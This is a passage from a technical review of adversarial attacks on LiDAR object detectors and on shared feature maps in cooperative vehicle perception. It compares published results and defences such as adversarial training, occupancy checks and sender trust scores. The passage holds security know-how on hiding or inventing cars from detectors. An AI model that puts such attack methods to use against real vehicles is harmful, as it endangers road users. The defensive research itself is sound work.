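The confidence scores suggest that the matching rule matters. When the attack shifted points, CenterPoint's confidence in cars fell by 42% on nuScenes but only 26% on Waymo, although it lost more AP on Waymo. FocalFormer3D's confidence fell by 59% on nuScenes and 12% on Waymo. This pattern would occur if a detector still reported cars confidently but placed their boxes slightly wrong. Scoring the Waymo detections by the nuScenes rule would show how many cars the detectors had actually missed. Researchers could test the effect of density by removing some of Waymo's laser beams, retraining the detectors and repeating the attack.

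### Eight detectors on KITTI

Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors with three attacks, each using the target detector's gradients. The first shifted points by up to 10 centimetres, and the second removed 2% of them. The third added 164 points, which started at the positions of the most sensitive existing points and moved by up to 30 centimetres. The table gives the mAP ratios in per cent, so lower values mean more damage.

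| Detector | Works on | Points shifted | Points removed | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | voxels | 80.2 | 64.8 | 91.5 |
| Part-A² | voxels | 75.1 | 64.5 | 92.6 |
| SECOND | voxels | 70.8 | 67.9 | 85.5 |
| PDV | voxels | 61.6 | 48.1 | 64.1 |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 49.8 | 63.2 | 90.6 |
| 3DSSD | points | 19.1 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| PointRCNN | points | 14.4 | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 7.3 | 65.1 | 89.8 |

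PointPillars' mAP fell from 67.22 to 4.89, about 7.3% of its original value, when its points were shifted. The 72.82% in the paper's running text is a misprint.

The detectors differ much less when an attack removes points, except that PDV is more fragile than the rest, despite having the highest clean mAP of the eight. Zhang and colleagues suspect PDV's module that counts points in each proposed box, since removing or adding points changes the count directly. They found no clear effect on robustness from model size or from whether the detector refines its boxes in a second stage.

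The first column gives voxel-based detectors an unfair advantage because their gradients are a poor guide for moving points, as Zhang and colleagues warn. The next table compares that column with results for points crafted on a segmentation network, which don't depend on the gradients of the detectors being tested. The last column gives the lowest ratio from any of their tests with points shifted at 10 centimetres, including those with points crafted on other detectors and on Waymo.

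| Detector | Own gradients | Segmentation network | Lowest in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDV | 61.6 | 61.7 | 48.9 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 80.2 | 60.0 | 47.8 |
| Part-A² | 75.1 | 47.4 | 44.1 |
| SECOND | 70.8 | 48.1 | 41.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 49.8 | 43.2 | 37.7 |
| 3DSSD | 19.1 | 62.2 | 19.1 |
| PointRCNN | 14.4 | 56.9 | 14.4 |
| PointPillars | 7.3 | 80.2 | 7.3 |

PointPillars goes from the worst detector to the best when the points come from the segmentation network. It also keeps at least 80% of its mAP when the points are crafted on the other seven detectors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its unusual encoder. PointPillars may therefore be the hardest of these detectors to attack without access to the model.

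In the last column, voxel-based detectors still do better than point-based ones, but the gap between SECOND and PointRCNN shrinks from 56 percentage points to 27.

### The offsets in a pillar's inputs

Zhang and colleagues also investigated why PointPillars is so fragile when an attacker has access to its gradients. They first varied the pillar width from 8 to 20 centimetres. At a perturbation limit of 10 centimetres, the mAP ratio stayed below 8% for every width, with no clear trend.

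They then left out one or both kinds of offset from the encoder's inputs. Without either, the detector was far more robust.

| Inputs besides coordinates and intensity | mAP ratio at 5 cm | mAP ratio at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.8% | 64.3% |
| offset from average position | 49.7% | 25.2% |
| offset from pillar centre | 36.5% | 11.6% |
| both | 32.9% | 7.3% |

The different ranges of the inputs probably explain much of this. A point's forward coordinate ranges over about 70 metres, so moving the point by 5 centimetres changes that input by less than a thousandth of its range. The point's offset from the centre of a 16-centimetre pillar ranges from −8 to 8 centimetres, so the same movement changes it by almost a third of its range.

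A channel with a weight of 10 per metre on the centre offset varies by 1.6 within a pillar, and a 5-centimetre shift changes it by 0.5. With the same weight on the forward coordinate, the shift would still change the channel by 0.5, but the channel would vary by 700 across the scene. Batch normalization divides by the spread of the values, so the change would be almost zero after normalization. The offsets therefore make the encoder sensitive to both fine detail and small perturbations.

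This could explain part of the difference in robustness between PointPillars and SECOND, whose mean encoder uses no offsets. When PointPillars used only coordinates and intensity, it was almost as robust as SECOND. VoxelNet's original encoder also uses offsets from the average position, so it may share the weakness, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include it.

Adding the offsets from the centre to the other inputs reduced the ratio under attack from 25.2% to 7.3%. Lang and colleagues found that these offsets improve clean mAP by only half a percentage point.

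The 64.3% for the version without offsets may be too optimistic, because removing the offsets probably also makes the gradients less useful to PGD, and the experiment included no adversarial points crafted on another network.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

PointPillars is the only detector in both studies, and its results are reversed between them. Shifting points removed 93% of its mAP on KITTI but only 10% of its AP for cars on nuScenes. Adding points removed 10% of its mAP on KITTI and 85% of its AP for cars on nuScenes.

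The opposite results for added points are easier to explain. Zhang and colleagues spread 164 points over the whole scan, all within 30 centimetres of existing points. An attack that adds more points, or concentrates them on one car, can change the shared features of that car's pillars much more. Yang and colleagues hid 84% of cars from PointPillars with fewer than 100 added points per attack, so a large loss is plausible.

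When an attack shifts points, the size of the shifts could matter. In the KITTI study, the detectors differed little when the limit on shifts was small, and PointPillars' weakness appeared as the limit grew. If the shifts in the nuScenes study were only a centimetre or so, they may have been too small to reveal that weakness.

Gradients probably explain much of the difference between the results on SECOND and CenterPoint, which are both voxel-based detectors. On SECOND, the gradients used by ordinary PGD pointed the wrong way, and the attack sometimes improved the detector's accuracy. The attack that Chandorkar and colleagues used on CenterPoint may find better directions, for example because it lowers the detector's confidence instead of raising its whole training loss. CenterPoint has a mean encoder like SECOND's, so its 65.5% drop in performance is a reason to doubt that SECOND's apparent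 robustness would hold against a better attack.

Differences in clean accuracy also make it harder to compare how fragile the detectors are. PointPillars has a clean mAP of 35.9 on nuScenes, about half that of FocalFormer3D. It may detect mainly the easiest cars, which may also be the hardest to hide, and that would keep its relative loss small. On KITTI, its clean accuracy is close to that of the other detectors.

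The large losses in the two studies are compatible. An attack that disables PointPillars proves that PointPillars is fragile, even if a later attack fails against it, and the same is true of CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D. The studies conflict only if small losses are read as evidence of robustness, and a small loss may just mean that the attack was a poor fit for the detector.

### Changes chosen without gradients

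Applying the same simple changes to every detector can remove the influence of gradients. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) did this with six detectors on KITTI: Part-A², PointPillars, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, SECOND and VoxSeT, a voxel-based detector with a transformer. They changed a quarter or half of the points in each detected object, using five levels of perturbation.

| Level | Change to the object's points |
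|---|---|
| 1 | shift random points a short way in random directions |
| 2 | move random points towards the object's centre |
| 3 | move the outermost points towards the centre |
| 4 | add or remove points at random |
| 5 | add or remove points in the outer part of the object |

Level 1 had no significant effect on any detector. It moves a point by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 4.5 centimetres for a typical car, but PGD with a limit of 5 centimetres left PointPillars with a third of its mAP. PGD moved every point in the scan, while Level 1 moved only half of those on the objects. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the direction in which points move matters far more than the distance.

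Higher levels do much more damage. When half the points changed, the detectors kept about 75% of their mAP at level 2 and less than half at level 5. But these changes can be large. At levels 2 and 3, a point can move as far as the object's centre, which is nearly 2 metres away for a point on a car's bumper.

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari based the levels on the idea that the outer points matter most because they define an object's contour. Their results partly support this idea, since removing outer points at level 5 did more damage than random changes at level 4 when half the points changed. But when Chandorkar and colleagues divided each object's points into an inner and an outer half, attacks on either half usually succeeded about equally often.

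The rule-based tests produced no clear ranking of voxel-based, pillar-based and point-based detectors. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to keep the most accuracy from level 2 upwards, although PointRCNN had been one of the weakest detectors under PGD. PointRCNN's weakness under PGD more likely comes from using exact point positions, which give an attacker accurate gradients, than from an unusual sensitivity to damaged shapes in general.

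## What happens when vehicles send each other their features?

When a car works alone, its features stay inside its own computer. An attacker who controls that computer has little reason to perturb them, because editing the detector's list of boxes is easier. Perturbing features becomes useful in collaborative perception, where vehicles exchange data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. A vehicle that accepts features from others feeds them into its own network, so an attacker who controls one participating car can change what another car detects without touching that car's sensors or software.

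The shared features are usually bird's-eye-view maps, which later layers compute from the voxel features. An attacker who edits such a map bypasses voxelization and the voxel encoder, so the misleading gradients that made SECOND look robust don't arise.

### Points, features or boxes

Vehicles can send each other points (early fusion), features (intermediate fusion) or detected boxes (late fusion). According to *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), points preserve all the information but need a very fast connection, while boxes make it hard to benefit fully from cooperation. Features are a compromise and have become the dominant choice in research, but they are still large. The feature maps used in *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) have 32 × 32 cells and 256 channels, which takes about 1 MB at four bytes per number, compared with about 2 MB for the points of a KITTI scan.

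A receiver can only use features that are compatible with its own network. *HyDRA* (2026) therefore merges features directly only among vehicles with compatible models, and uses detected boxes from the rest. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two existing message standards, one from SAE and one from ETSI, that also share detected objects. Attacks on features therefore target the design most common in research, which differs from the one these standards describe.

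Encryption and digital signatures don't solve the problem because, as Zhang, Zhang and Mao point out, an attacker who takes part in the exchange has a valid identity. A signature proves who sent a message, but not that its contents are true. Secure hardware that protects the perception software could help, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider it difficult to deploy and itself vulnerable to attack.

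White-box access is also more realistic here than in attacks on a single car. If all vehicles run the same model, an attacker who controls one of them has a copy of it.

### The first attack on shared features

Tu and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2021. They tested it on V2VNet, a detector in which the receiver rotates and shifts the incoming feature maps into its own coordinates, merges them with a graph neural network and then predicts boxes. They used real driving logs, but a simulator calculated what the other vehicles in each scene would have scanned. Each scene had up to seven vehicles, including the attacker.

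The attacker changes each number in its map by at most 0.1, using the loss for hiding and inventing objects described earlier. It takes only one gradient step per scan, starting from the previous scan's perturbation, which it shifts to allow for its own movement. Successive scans are so similar that these single steps add up to something like a long PGD run. When the attacker started from scratch on each scan, the attack was much weaker, reducing the detector's AP to only 57.0 instead of 7.6.

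These are the results with two vehicles, at a required IoU of 0.7.

| Perturbation | AP |
|---|---|
| none | 82.2 |
| random noise within the same limit | no effect (no figure given) |
| computed on a separately trained network | 81.3 |
| computed on a network with aligned features | 72.5 |
| computed on the victim's own network | 7.6 |

Additional honest vehicles weaken the attack. If the receiver simply averages N maps and one of them contains a perturbation δ, the average becomes

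$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i+\delta\Big)=\bar F+\frac{\delta}{N}.$$

Averaging shrinks a change of 0.1 in one vehicle's features to 0.05 with two vehicles and to 0.017 with six. V2VNet merges features in a more complicated way, but its results follow the same trend. The attackers in this table optimise their perturbations jointly.

| Vehicles in total | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
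|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | – | – |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

One attacker lowers AP much less among six vehicles than among two. But the resulting AP of 76.2 is still below the 82.2 that two honest vehicles reach together, so a single attacker does more harm than losing four honest partners. Attackers also do more harm when they coordinate. Two attackers among six vehicles reduced AP to 54.5 when they worked together and to 64.0 when each ignored the other.

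### Why perturbations from another network fail

Adversarial points crafted on other networks halved SECOND's accuracy, but adversarial features crafted on another network barely affected V2VNet. A point's position means the same thing in every detector, whereas a feature has meaning only within the network that produced it. Training does not force two networks to arrange their features in the same way.

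Suppose a map has two channels, A and B, and the victim's network scores a car as 2A − B. A second network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, may store the same information in the opposite order and score the car as 2B − A. To lower the second network's score, an attacker raises A by 0.1 and lowers B by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.3. The same perturbation raises the score in the victim's network by 0.3, so the car becomes easier to detect.

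Tu and colleagues got around this by training a substitute network, or surrogate, whose features resemble the victim's. They assume the attacker can intercept the victim's messages but not the scans that produced them. The attacker therefore can't train the surrogate to reproduce the victim's features for each scan, and has to match their overall distribution.

A third network D, the discriminator, learns to tell the victim's maps from the surrogate's, while the surrogate learns both to detect objects and to fool D. If E_v is the victim's encoder, and E_s and G_s are the surrogate's encoder and its remaining layers, the training solves

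$$\min_{E_s,\,G_s}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{det}}+\beta\,\big[\log D(E_v(X))+\log\big(1-D(E_s(X))\big)\big].$$

D estimates the probability that a map came from the victim. L_det is the surrogate's detection loss, and β, set to 0.01, controls the weight given to resemblance. After this training, the surrogate's channels looked much like the victim's, and its perturbations lowered AP by about 10 points instead of one. Adding another method for improving transfer increased that drop by less than one point.

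Even when the aligned attack used a surrogate with the same architecture and training data as the victim, it was far weaker than the white-box attack. An outsider who had to guess both would probably achieve less.

Incompatible features give little protection against a participant who already has the model. They might help in mixed fleets, where vehicles run different networks. But these fleets need adapters to translate every vehicle's features into a common form, and the adapters could do much of the alignment for the attacker. Zhang, Zhang and Mao assume that an attacker in a mixed fleet would optimise on its own model and rely on the attack transferring to other models.

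### Hiding or inventing one chosen car

The 2021 attack causes as many errors as possible, which makes it easy to notice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues reproduced it on OPV2V, a simulated dataset with several connected vehicles in each scene. It caused an average of 3.6 missed detections and 56 false boxes per scan, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. They also object that the attacker needs the other vehicles' features from the same scan it is attacking, and these arrive too late to compute a perturbation.

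Their own attack targets one location. The attacker edits its own scan so that a car appears or disappears there, then computes the features and refines them with a gradient step. It changes only a 5 × 5 metre area of the map. To keep up with the scans, it prepares the perturbation from the previous scan and moves it to where the target will be next. This took 89 milliseconds on average on an in-vehicle computer, just within the 100 milliseconds between scans.

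They compared attacks on all three kinds of shared data, with 300 simulated scenarios each for inventing and hiding a car.

| Shared data | Cars invented | Cars hidden |
|---|---|---|
| points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When vehicles share boxes, an attacker can invent a car just by sending a false box, but can almost never hide one, because the box from any honest vehicle that sees the car remains. With feature sharing, the receiver merges the features before deciding whether there is a car, so one sender's features can cancel the others'. Feature sharing is therefore the most vulnerable of the three methods to attacks that hide cars, and missing a real car is arguably more dangerous than detecting a false one.

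The criterion for inventing a car is lenient, since any predicted box that overlaps the chosen location at all counts as a success. The boxes invented by perturbing features had an average IoU of only 0.46 with the target. Hiding a car has a strict criterion that no predicted box may overlap it, so the cars counted as hidden were missing from the output, not just slightly displaced.

The attack on points worked best when the attacker had a good view of the target and the honest vehicles didn't. The attack on features depended much less on the view, presumably because the altered features don't have to match anything the attacker's laser could have measured. Success rates were similar whether the detector used a PointPillars or VoxelNet encoder.

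### Checking the result against free space

To detect such attacks, Zhang, Jin and colleagues have each vehicle also send an occupancy map, a simpler description of the scene that marks areas of the ground as free, occupied or unknown. The vehicle computes this map directly from its LiDAR points by removing those on the ground and grouping the rest. The map takes up only about 10 KB.

The receiver merges the occupancy maps and compares them with its detections. A box over ground that another vehicle observed as free suggests that an attacker added a fake car, and an occupied patch of road without a box suggests that an attacker hid a real one. The receiver gives priority to its own map over the others. An attacker can also send a false map, but can't change what honest vehicles observed.

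According to the paper's abstract, the check detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the detailed results show detection rates of 81% to 84% for each type of attack. The check also detected the 2021 attack in every scan, which was expected because that attack produces dozens of false boxes.

The check fails if no honest vehicle sees the area. This was rare near the victim in the simulated scenes, where honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres and 95.6% within 30 metres, but those scenes had three to five connected vehicles. On a road with only the attacker and the victim, the check could use only the victim's own view, and vehicles collaborate mainly to detect objects hidden from that view.

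### Making the merged features harder to corrupt

Another approach keeps every sender in the group and makes the network less sensitive to bad features. Tu and colleagues trained V2VNet on perturbed feature maps, computing a new perturbation for every training example. The table shows the AP with four vehicles for different numbers of attackers during training and testing.

| Attackers in training | None in test | One | Two | Three |
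|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| one | 90.1 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| three | 89.6 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 |

Training V2VNet with one attacker almost eliminates the damage from one attacker, without reducing accuracy when there is no attack. However, the tests used the same kind of attack as the training, with the same limit of 0.1. The targeted attack of 2023 has no such limit and only keeps the features within their normal range. Nobody has shown that this training protects V2VNet against that attack.

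One defence that doesn't require knowing the attack is to replace the averages in V2VNet's merging step with medians, since a single extreme value has little effect on a median, however large it is. With six vehicles and one attacker, this raised AP under attack from 76.2 to 86.3, but clean AP fell from 92.9 to 90.8. The loss reflects a problem for any defence based on agreement, because collaboration is most useful when one vehicle sees something the others can't, and that vehicle's features then look like outliers too.

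### Comparing and excluding senders

Hu and colleagues detect malicious senders by subtracting each incoming feature map from the receiver's own. The difference should be small in areas that both vehicles see, but a perturbation leaves a trace in it. They generated 42,200 labelled examples from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, and trained a classifier on 80% of them to recognise these traces. With a perturbation limit of 0.25, the classifier caught 97% of malicious maps when given the difference, compared with 62% when given the two maps side by side.

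The receiver recovers most of its accuracy when it drops the suspected attackers. With one attacker and the same limit, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 25.2 without the defence and 71.9 with it, compared with 79.9 when nobody attacked. With two attackers, AP was 14.4 without the defence and 68.2 with it.

The classifier was less reliable with a limit of 0.1. It still caught about 99% of the perturbations from multi-step gradient attacks, but only 57% of those from a single gradient step and 56% of random noise. Missing the noise may not matter much, since noise of this size did no harm in the 2021 experiments. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test features optimised to fool the classifier, though an attacker who knew about the classifier would naturally try this.

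**Without a trusted vehicle.** This classifier assumes that the receiver's own features are correct. *All Vehicles Can Lie*, a study from March 2026, drops that assumption because an attacker could also interfere with the receiver's LiDAR. It uses the boxes from the previous scan as the reference. If M boxes match between two scans with n₁ and n₂ boxes, their similarity is

$$\frac{M}{n_1+n_2-M}.$$

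If each scan has ten boxes and nine of them match, the similarity is 0.82. If an attack adds 20 false boxes to the second scan, the similarity drops to 0.29. The study measured similar values, about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 with one.

For each scan, the method divides the vehicles into two groups, merges each group's features separately and checks both sets of boxes against the reference. The probability that a random group contains none of k attackers is about 2⁻ᵏ, so if a quarter of the checks succeed, there are probably two attackers. The method also records how often each vehicle was in a successful group, uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that it is honest, and excludes the vehicles least likely to be honest.

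This took an average of 2.5 checks per scan with five vehicles, compared with about seven for two earlier methods. In the tests, the method identified every attacker, although in one setting it also excluded 6% of the honest vehicles. According to the abstract, it restores precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of the level before the attack, but the detailed results show that these percentages are the share of the lost AP that it recovers.

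The study also reports how well a vehicle detects objects on its own, a useful baseline because any vehicle can ignore what the others send. This table gives the AP at an IoU of 0.5 on V2X-Sim, under PGD with two attackers among five vehicles.

| Situation | AP |
|---|---|
| collaboration, no attack | 80.7 |
| collaboration, attack, no defence | 17.0 |
| collaboration, attack, with the defence | 68.9 |
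| no collaboration | 56.4 |

Without a defence, the vehicle would do far better alone. The defence makes collaboration worthwhile again but restores only about half of its original benefit. Part of the loss is unavoidable because two of the five vehicles no longer contribute.

The method assumes that the first scan is free of attacks, and it becomes slow in large groups. Identifying the attackers took about four scans with five vehicles, about 100 with 15, and up to 500 with 20, which is 50 seconds at ten scans a second.

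### Several attackers who resemble each other

A defence that relies on the majority can fail when a large share of the group are attackers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, studied this with Where2comm, a system that saves bandwidth by sending only the parts of the map it scores as most informative. Malicious features that look informative pass this selection and then receive a large weight in the merged map.

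Their main test used Pretend Benign, an attack that Lin and colleagues published in 2025. It causes fewer errors than PGD but is harder to notice. On OPV2V, one PGD attacker cut AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 91 to 4 and produced about 30 false boxes per scan. Pretend Benign cut AP to 37 and produced fewer than three false boxes per scan, compared with about one without an attack.

GLST bases each sender's trust score on how far its whole map is from the others, how much it differs in areas where the receiver is unsure, and whether its overall pattern resembles the receiver's own. Senders with low scores have less influence on the merged map. He and colleagues compared it with two earlier defences. ROBOSAC tries random groups of senders until it finds one whose boxes agree with the receiver's, and LUCIA gives less weight to senders whose features are far from everyone else's. The table gives AP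 at an IoU of 0.5 under Pretend Benign.

| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 49 | 85 | 82 |
| 2 | 22 | 75 | 25 | 79 |
| 3 | 17 | 66 | 13 | 67 |
| 4 | 9 | 50 | 11 | 67 |

LUCIA is the best defence against one attacker but nearly useless against two, because the attackers' features resemble each other even without coordination, so their distances to the rest of the group look normal. GLST worked better against multiple attackers, but with three it was hardly better than ROBOSAC, an older and simpler method.

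### One lie among many correct reports

Most of these defences check a sender's whole map or all its boxes, so they are best at detecting attacks that change a lot. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that existing checks missed most attacks that shifted a real car only slightly. A check restricted to the features around objects that matter for driving caught many more of them, though not all.

Liu and colleagues address a similar problem in defences that build up trust over time. Suppose a vehicle reports ten objects in each of 20 scans, and one of the ten doesn't exist. That makes 180 correct reports and 20 false ones. A simple Bayesian trust score, starting from one imaginary report of each kind, is

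$$\frac{180+1}{200+2}=0.90.$$

The vehicle still looks reliable. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the correct reports accumulate along with the false ones. If the receiver instead keeps a separate score for each object, the score for the invented object is 1/22, or 0.05.

When vehicles share features, the receiver first decodes each sender's feature map into boxes separately. SABER then scores the sender on each object that it repeatedly omits or invents, as judged by the other vehicles' reports, and caps the sender's trust at the lowest of these scores. On OPV2V, SABER's detection rate for attacks that invent a car was up to 96 percentage points higher than ROBOSAC's and up to 67 points higher than LUCIA's, with fewer false alarms than either. SABER needs other vehicles that can see the same place, and it assumes a single attacker, so it doesn't replace defences against several attackers.

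### Evidence from real vehicles

V2X-Sim and OPV2V are simulated, so all results for the classifier, *All Vehicles Can Lie*, GLST and SABER come from simulation. The 2021 experiments used real driving logs, but the scans of the other vehicles were synthetic. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also tested their small shifts on V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles, but their results on braking and collision risk come from a driving simulator.

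Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran the most realistic tests, at Mcity, a University of Michigan test site built like a small town. They drove three cars with LiDAR and radio equipment through eight scenarios and applied the attacks to the recorded data afterwards, so no moving car received malicious features by radio. The collisions and emergency braking are how Baidu's Apollo software reacted to the altered recordings.

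In one scenario, the victim turns right at a green light while the attacker invents a car in its path. The invented car appeared in 76% of frames when the attacker altered points and in 92% when it altered features. In another, the victim pulls out of a parking space while a car approaches from behind. The attacker hid that car in 96% of frames by altering features. The occupancy check gave a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential collision in this scenario, and at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking in the others. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, which could be enough for an automated emergency stop on a dry road.

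Radio links lose messages, and vehicles don't scan at the same moment. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues simulated the loss of 10% of messages, the attacks still succeeded at least 60% of the time. Timing errors were a bigger problem for the defence. With scans up to 100 milliseconds out of step, the occupancy check found only 35% of all false boxes and 15% of all missed objects, including errors the detector would make without an attack. Correcting the maps for the movement of objects between scans raised these rates to 60% and 40%.

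## Which defences have been shown to help?

For a single vehicle's detector, the best-supported defence is adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked scans. On KITTI, it raised PointPillars' mAP under attack from about 5 to 47. The evidence for voxel-based detectors is weaker, because the attack seems to have stopped working in the main experiment. Transforming the scan before detection helps only if the attacker doesn't know about it.

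### Transforming the scan first

A perturbation is fitted to the exact positions of the points, so changing those positions might make it less effective. Zhang and colleagues tried seven transformations that a detector could apply to every scan: mirroring it, enlarging it by 2.5%, rotating it by 22.5 degrees, adding random noise of about a centimetre, rounding the coordinates to whole centimetres, dropping 5% of the points at random, and removing outliers from clusters of points. After mirroring, enlarging or rotating, the software reverses the change in the detected boxes.

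The table gives mAP ratios as percentages under PGD with a 10-centimetre limit. An "aware" attacker knows the transformation and takes it into account.

| Transformation | SECOND, unaware | SECOND, aware | PointPillars, unaware | PointPillars, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8 | 70.8 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| mirror | 73.2 | 68.0 | 41.7 | 8.6 |
| enlarge | 74.0 | 68.8 | 52.1 | 7.7 |
| rotate | 75.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 7.7 |
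| round | 69.7 | 68.6 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| add noise | 69.4 | 65.5 | 14.1 | 6.8 |
| drop points | 72.0 | 66.6 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| remove outliers | 64.8 | 61.4 | 9.4 | 7.1 |

Rotation appears to be an excellent defence for PointPillars only when the attacker doesn't know about it. It probably works in that case because the attack exploits each point's offset from the centre of its pillar. Even the 2.5% enlargement shifts a point at a range of 20 metres by half a metre, or three pillar widths, so the point lands in a different pillar with a different offset. Rounding moves a coordinate by at most half a centimetre, which leaves most of a 10-centimetre perturbation intact.

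An aware attacker simply includes the transformation in the calculation. If the detector rotates the scan by a matrix R, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_X L(RX)=R^{\top}\,\nabla_Z L(Z)\Big|_{Z=RX}.$$

The attacker computes the gradient on the rotated scan, then rotates the gradient back by the same angle without loss. Against random noise, the attacker averages the gradients over many noisy copies, a method called expectation over transformation. Zhang and colleagues justify this test with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

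SECOND's ratios stay fairly high against the aware attacker, but they were just as high without a defence. The attack still relies on SECOND's misleading gradients. Points crafted on the segmentation network cut SECOND's ratio to 48%, so they would have been a harder test of the transformations.

Against attacks that remove points, no transformation raised the eight detectors' average ratio by more than about one percentage point, since none can restore missing points. Against attacks that add points, enlarging the scan raised the average from 82% to 88%. Removing outliers raised it only to 84%, probably because the added points lie close to real ones. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence only with attacks that shift points.

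### Training on attacked scans

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the scan. For N training scans, it looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{d(X_i,X'_i)\le\epsilon} L(X'_i,Y_i;\theta).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the most harmful change to each scan for the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked scans. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so researchers approximate it with PGD. With 40 steps per scan, training would take roughly 40 times as long. To save time, Zhang and colleagues trained with a single step and a perturbation limit of 5 centimetres, then tested the detectors with a limit of 10 centimetres.

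| Detector | Clean mAP, before → after | mAP under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 → 65.6 | 49.3 → 85.0 |
| PDV | 75.9 → 71.7 | 46.8 → 87.6 |
| Part-A² | 74.9 → 72.7 | 56.2 → 83.3 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 74.4 → 73.2 | 59.7 → 69.7 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 → 73.3 | 35.4 → 60.5 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 → 64.7 | 4.9 → 47.2 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 → 70.9 | 10.5 → 38.4 |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 → 69.9 | 13.6 → 34.7 |

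The first three rows can't be measurements of robustness. After training, SECOND scores 19 points higher on attacked scans than on clean ones, even though an attacker could always keep the score at the clean level by leaving the scan unchanged.

One possible explanation is that the detector learns to infer object locations from the perturbation, which may reveal them because the attack uses the true boxes to compute it. But then PointPillars and PointRCNN should benefit too, and both remain much less accurate under attack.

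A more likely cause seems to be that Zhang and colleagues reverse the gradient when they attack voxel-based detectors. If training made the gradient point the right way again, every step of the reversed attack would help the detector. The reversed attack had already improved SECOND's accuracy when its voxels were 20 centimetres wide. Repeating the test with the ordinary gradient, or with points crafted on another network, would show whether this is the reason.

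The PointPillars result is more believable. The detector keeps 73% of its clean mAP under attack, compared with 7% before the defence, and loses 2.5 points on clean scans. This result may still be too optimistic, because training against one-step attacks can cause a network to mask its gradients.

For voxel-based detectors, the removal attack provides better evidence. It ranks points by the size of their gradients and ignores direction, so a wrong sign doesn't matter. With 2% of the points removed, adversarial training raised SECOND's mAP from 47.3 to 56.8, Part-A²'s from 48.3 to 58.4 and PDV's from 36.5 to 58.1. None of the three lost more than 0.7 mAP on clean scans.

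Ordinary data augmentation was not an effective substitute. When Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on scans in which they had randomly dropped, swapped and mixed parts of objects, SECOND's ratio under shifted points rose only from 70.8% to 72.5%.

### Balancing clean and attacked scans

To limit the loss of clean accuracy, Zhang and colleagues developed balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT). It computes one loss on the clean scan and one on the attacked scan, then gives more weight to whichever is larger. The first step turns the two losses into shares that add up to 1:

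$$p_{\text{clean}}=\frac{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}}{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}+e^{-L_{\text{adv}}}},\qquad p_{\text{adv}}=1-p_{\text{clean}}.$$

A large share means that the scan is currently easy for the detector. Each share then gives a raw weight,

$$\tilde w=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p+\zeta,$$

with γ = 2 and ζ = 0.5. Dividing both raw weights by their sum gives the final weights. The constant ζ stops the easier scan's weight from falling to almost nothing as soon as the losses differ.

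If the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the final weights are 0.30 and 0.70. The detector therefore learns mostly from the attacked scan until the two losses are closer.

BAFT gave higher clean accuracy than conventional adversarial training in all 24 combinations of eight detectors and three attacks. With BAFT, SECOND's clean mAP rose to 70.4, slightly above its level with normal training. The difference between the two methods was largest for PointRCNN, whose clean mAP fell from 72.6 to 36.9 after conventional adversarial training on scans with added points, but only to 63.1 after BAFT.

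BAFT sometimes reduces robustness as a trade-off. With BAFT, PointPillars scored 44.9 when the attack shifted points, compared with 47.2 after conventional training, and SECOND scored 51.3 instead of 56.8 when the attack removed points.

The weighting formula accounts for only part of the benefit. On PDV, conventional training gave a clean mAP of 71.7, adding the clean and attacked losses without the formula gave 73.6, and BAFT gave 74.3. The formula also raised PDV's mAP under attack from 72.5 to 76.6, but this is again higher than the clean score, so it is weak evidence of robustness.

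Tests with natural errors do not use gradients, so misleading gradients cannot inflate their results. In these tests, BAFT with removed points modestly improved SECOND's mAP. It was 3.1 points higher when the simulated sensor lost half its beams, 3.6 points higher when each object lost half its points, and 0.9 points higher in simulated snow.

### Is the modified PointPillars robust by design?

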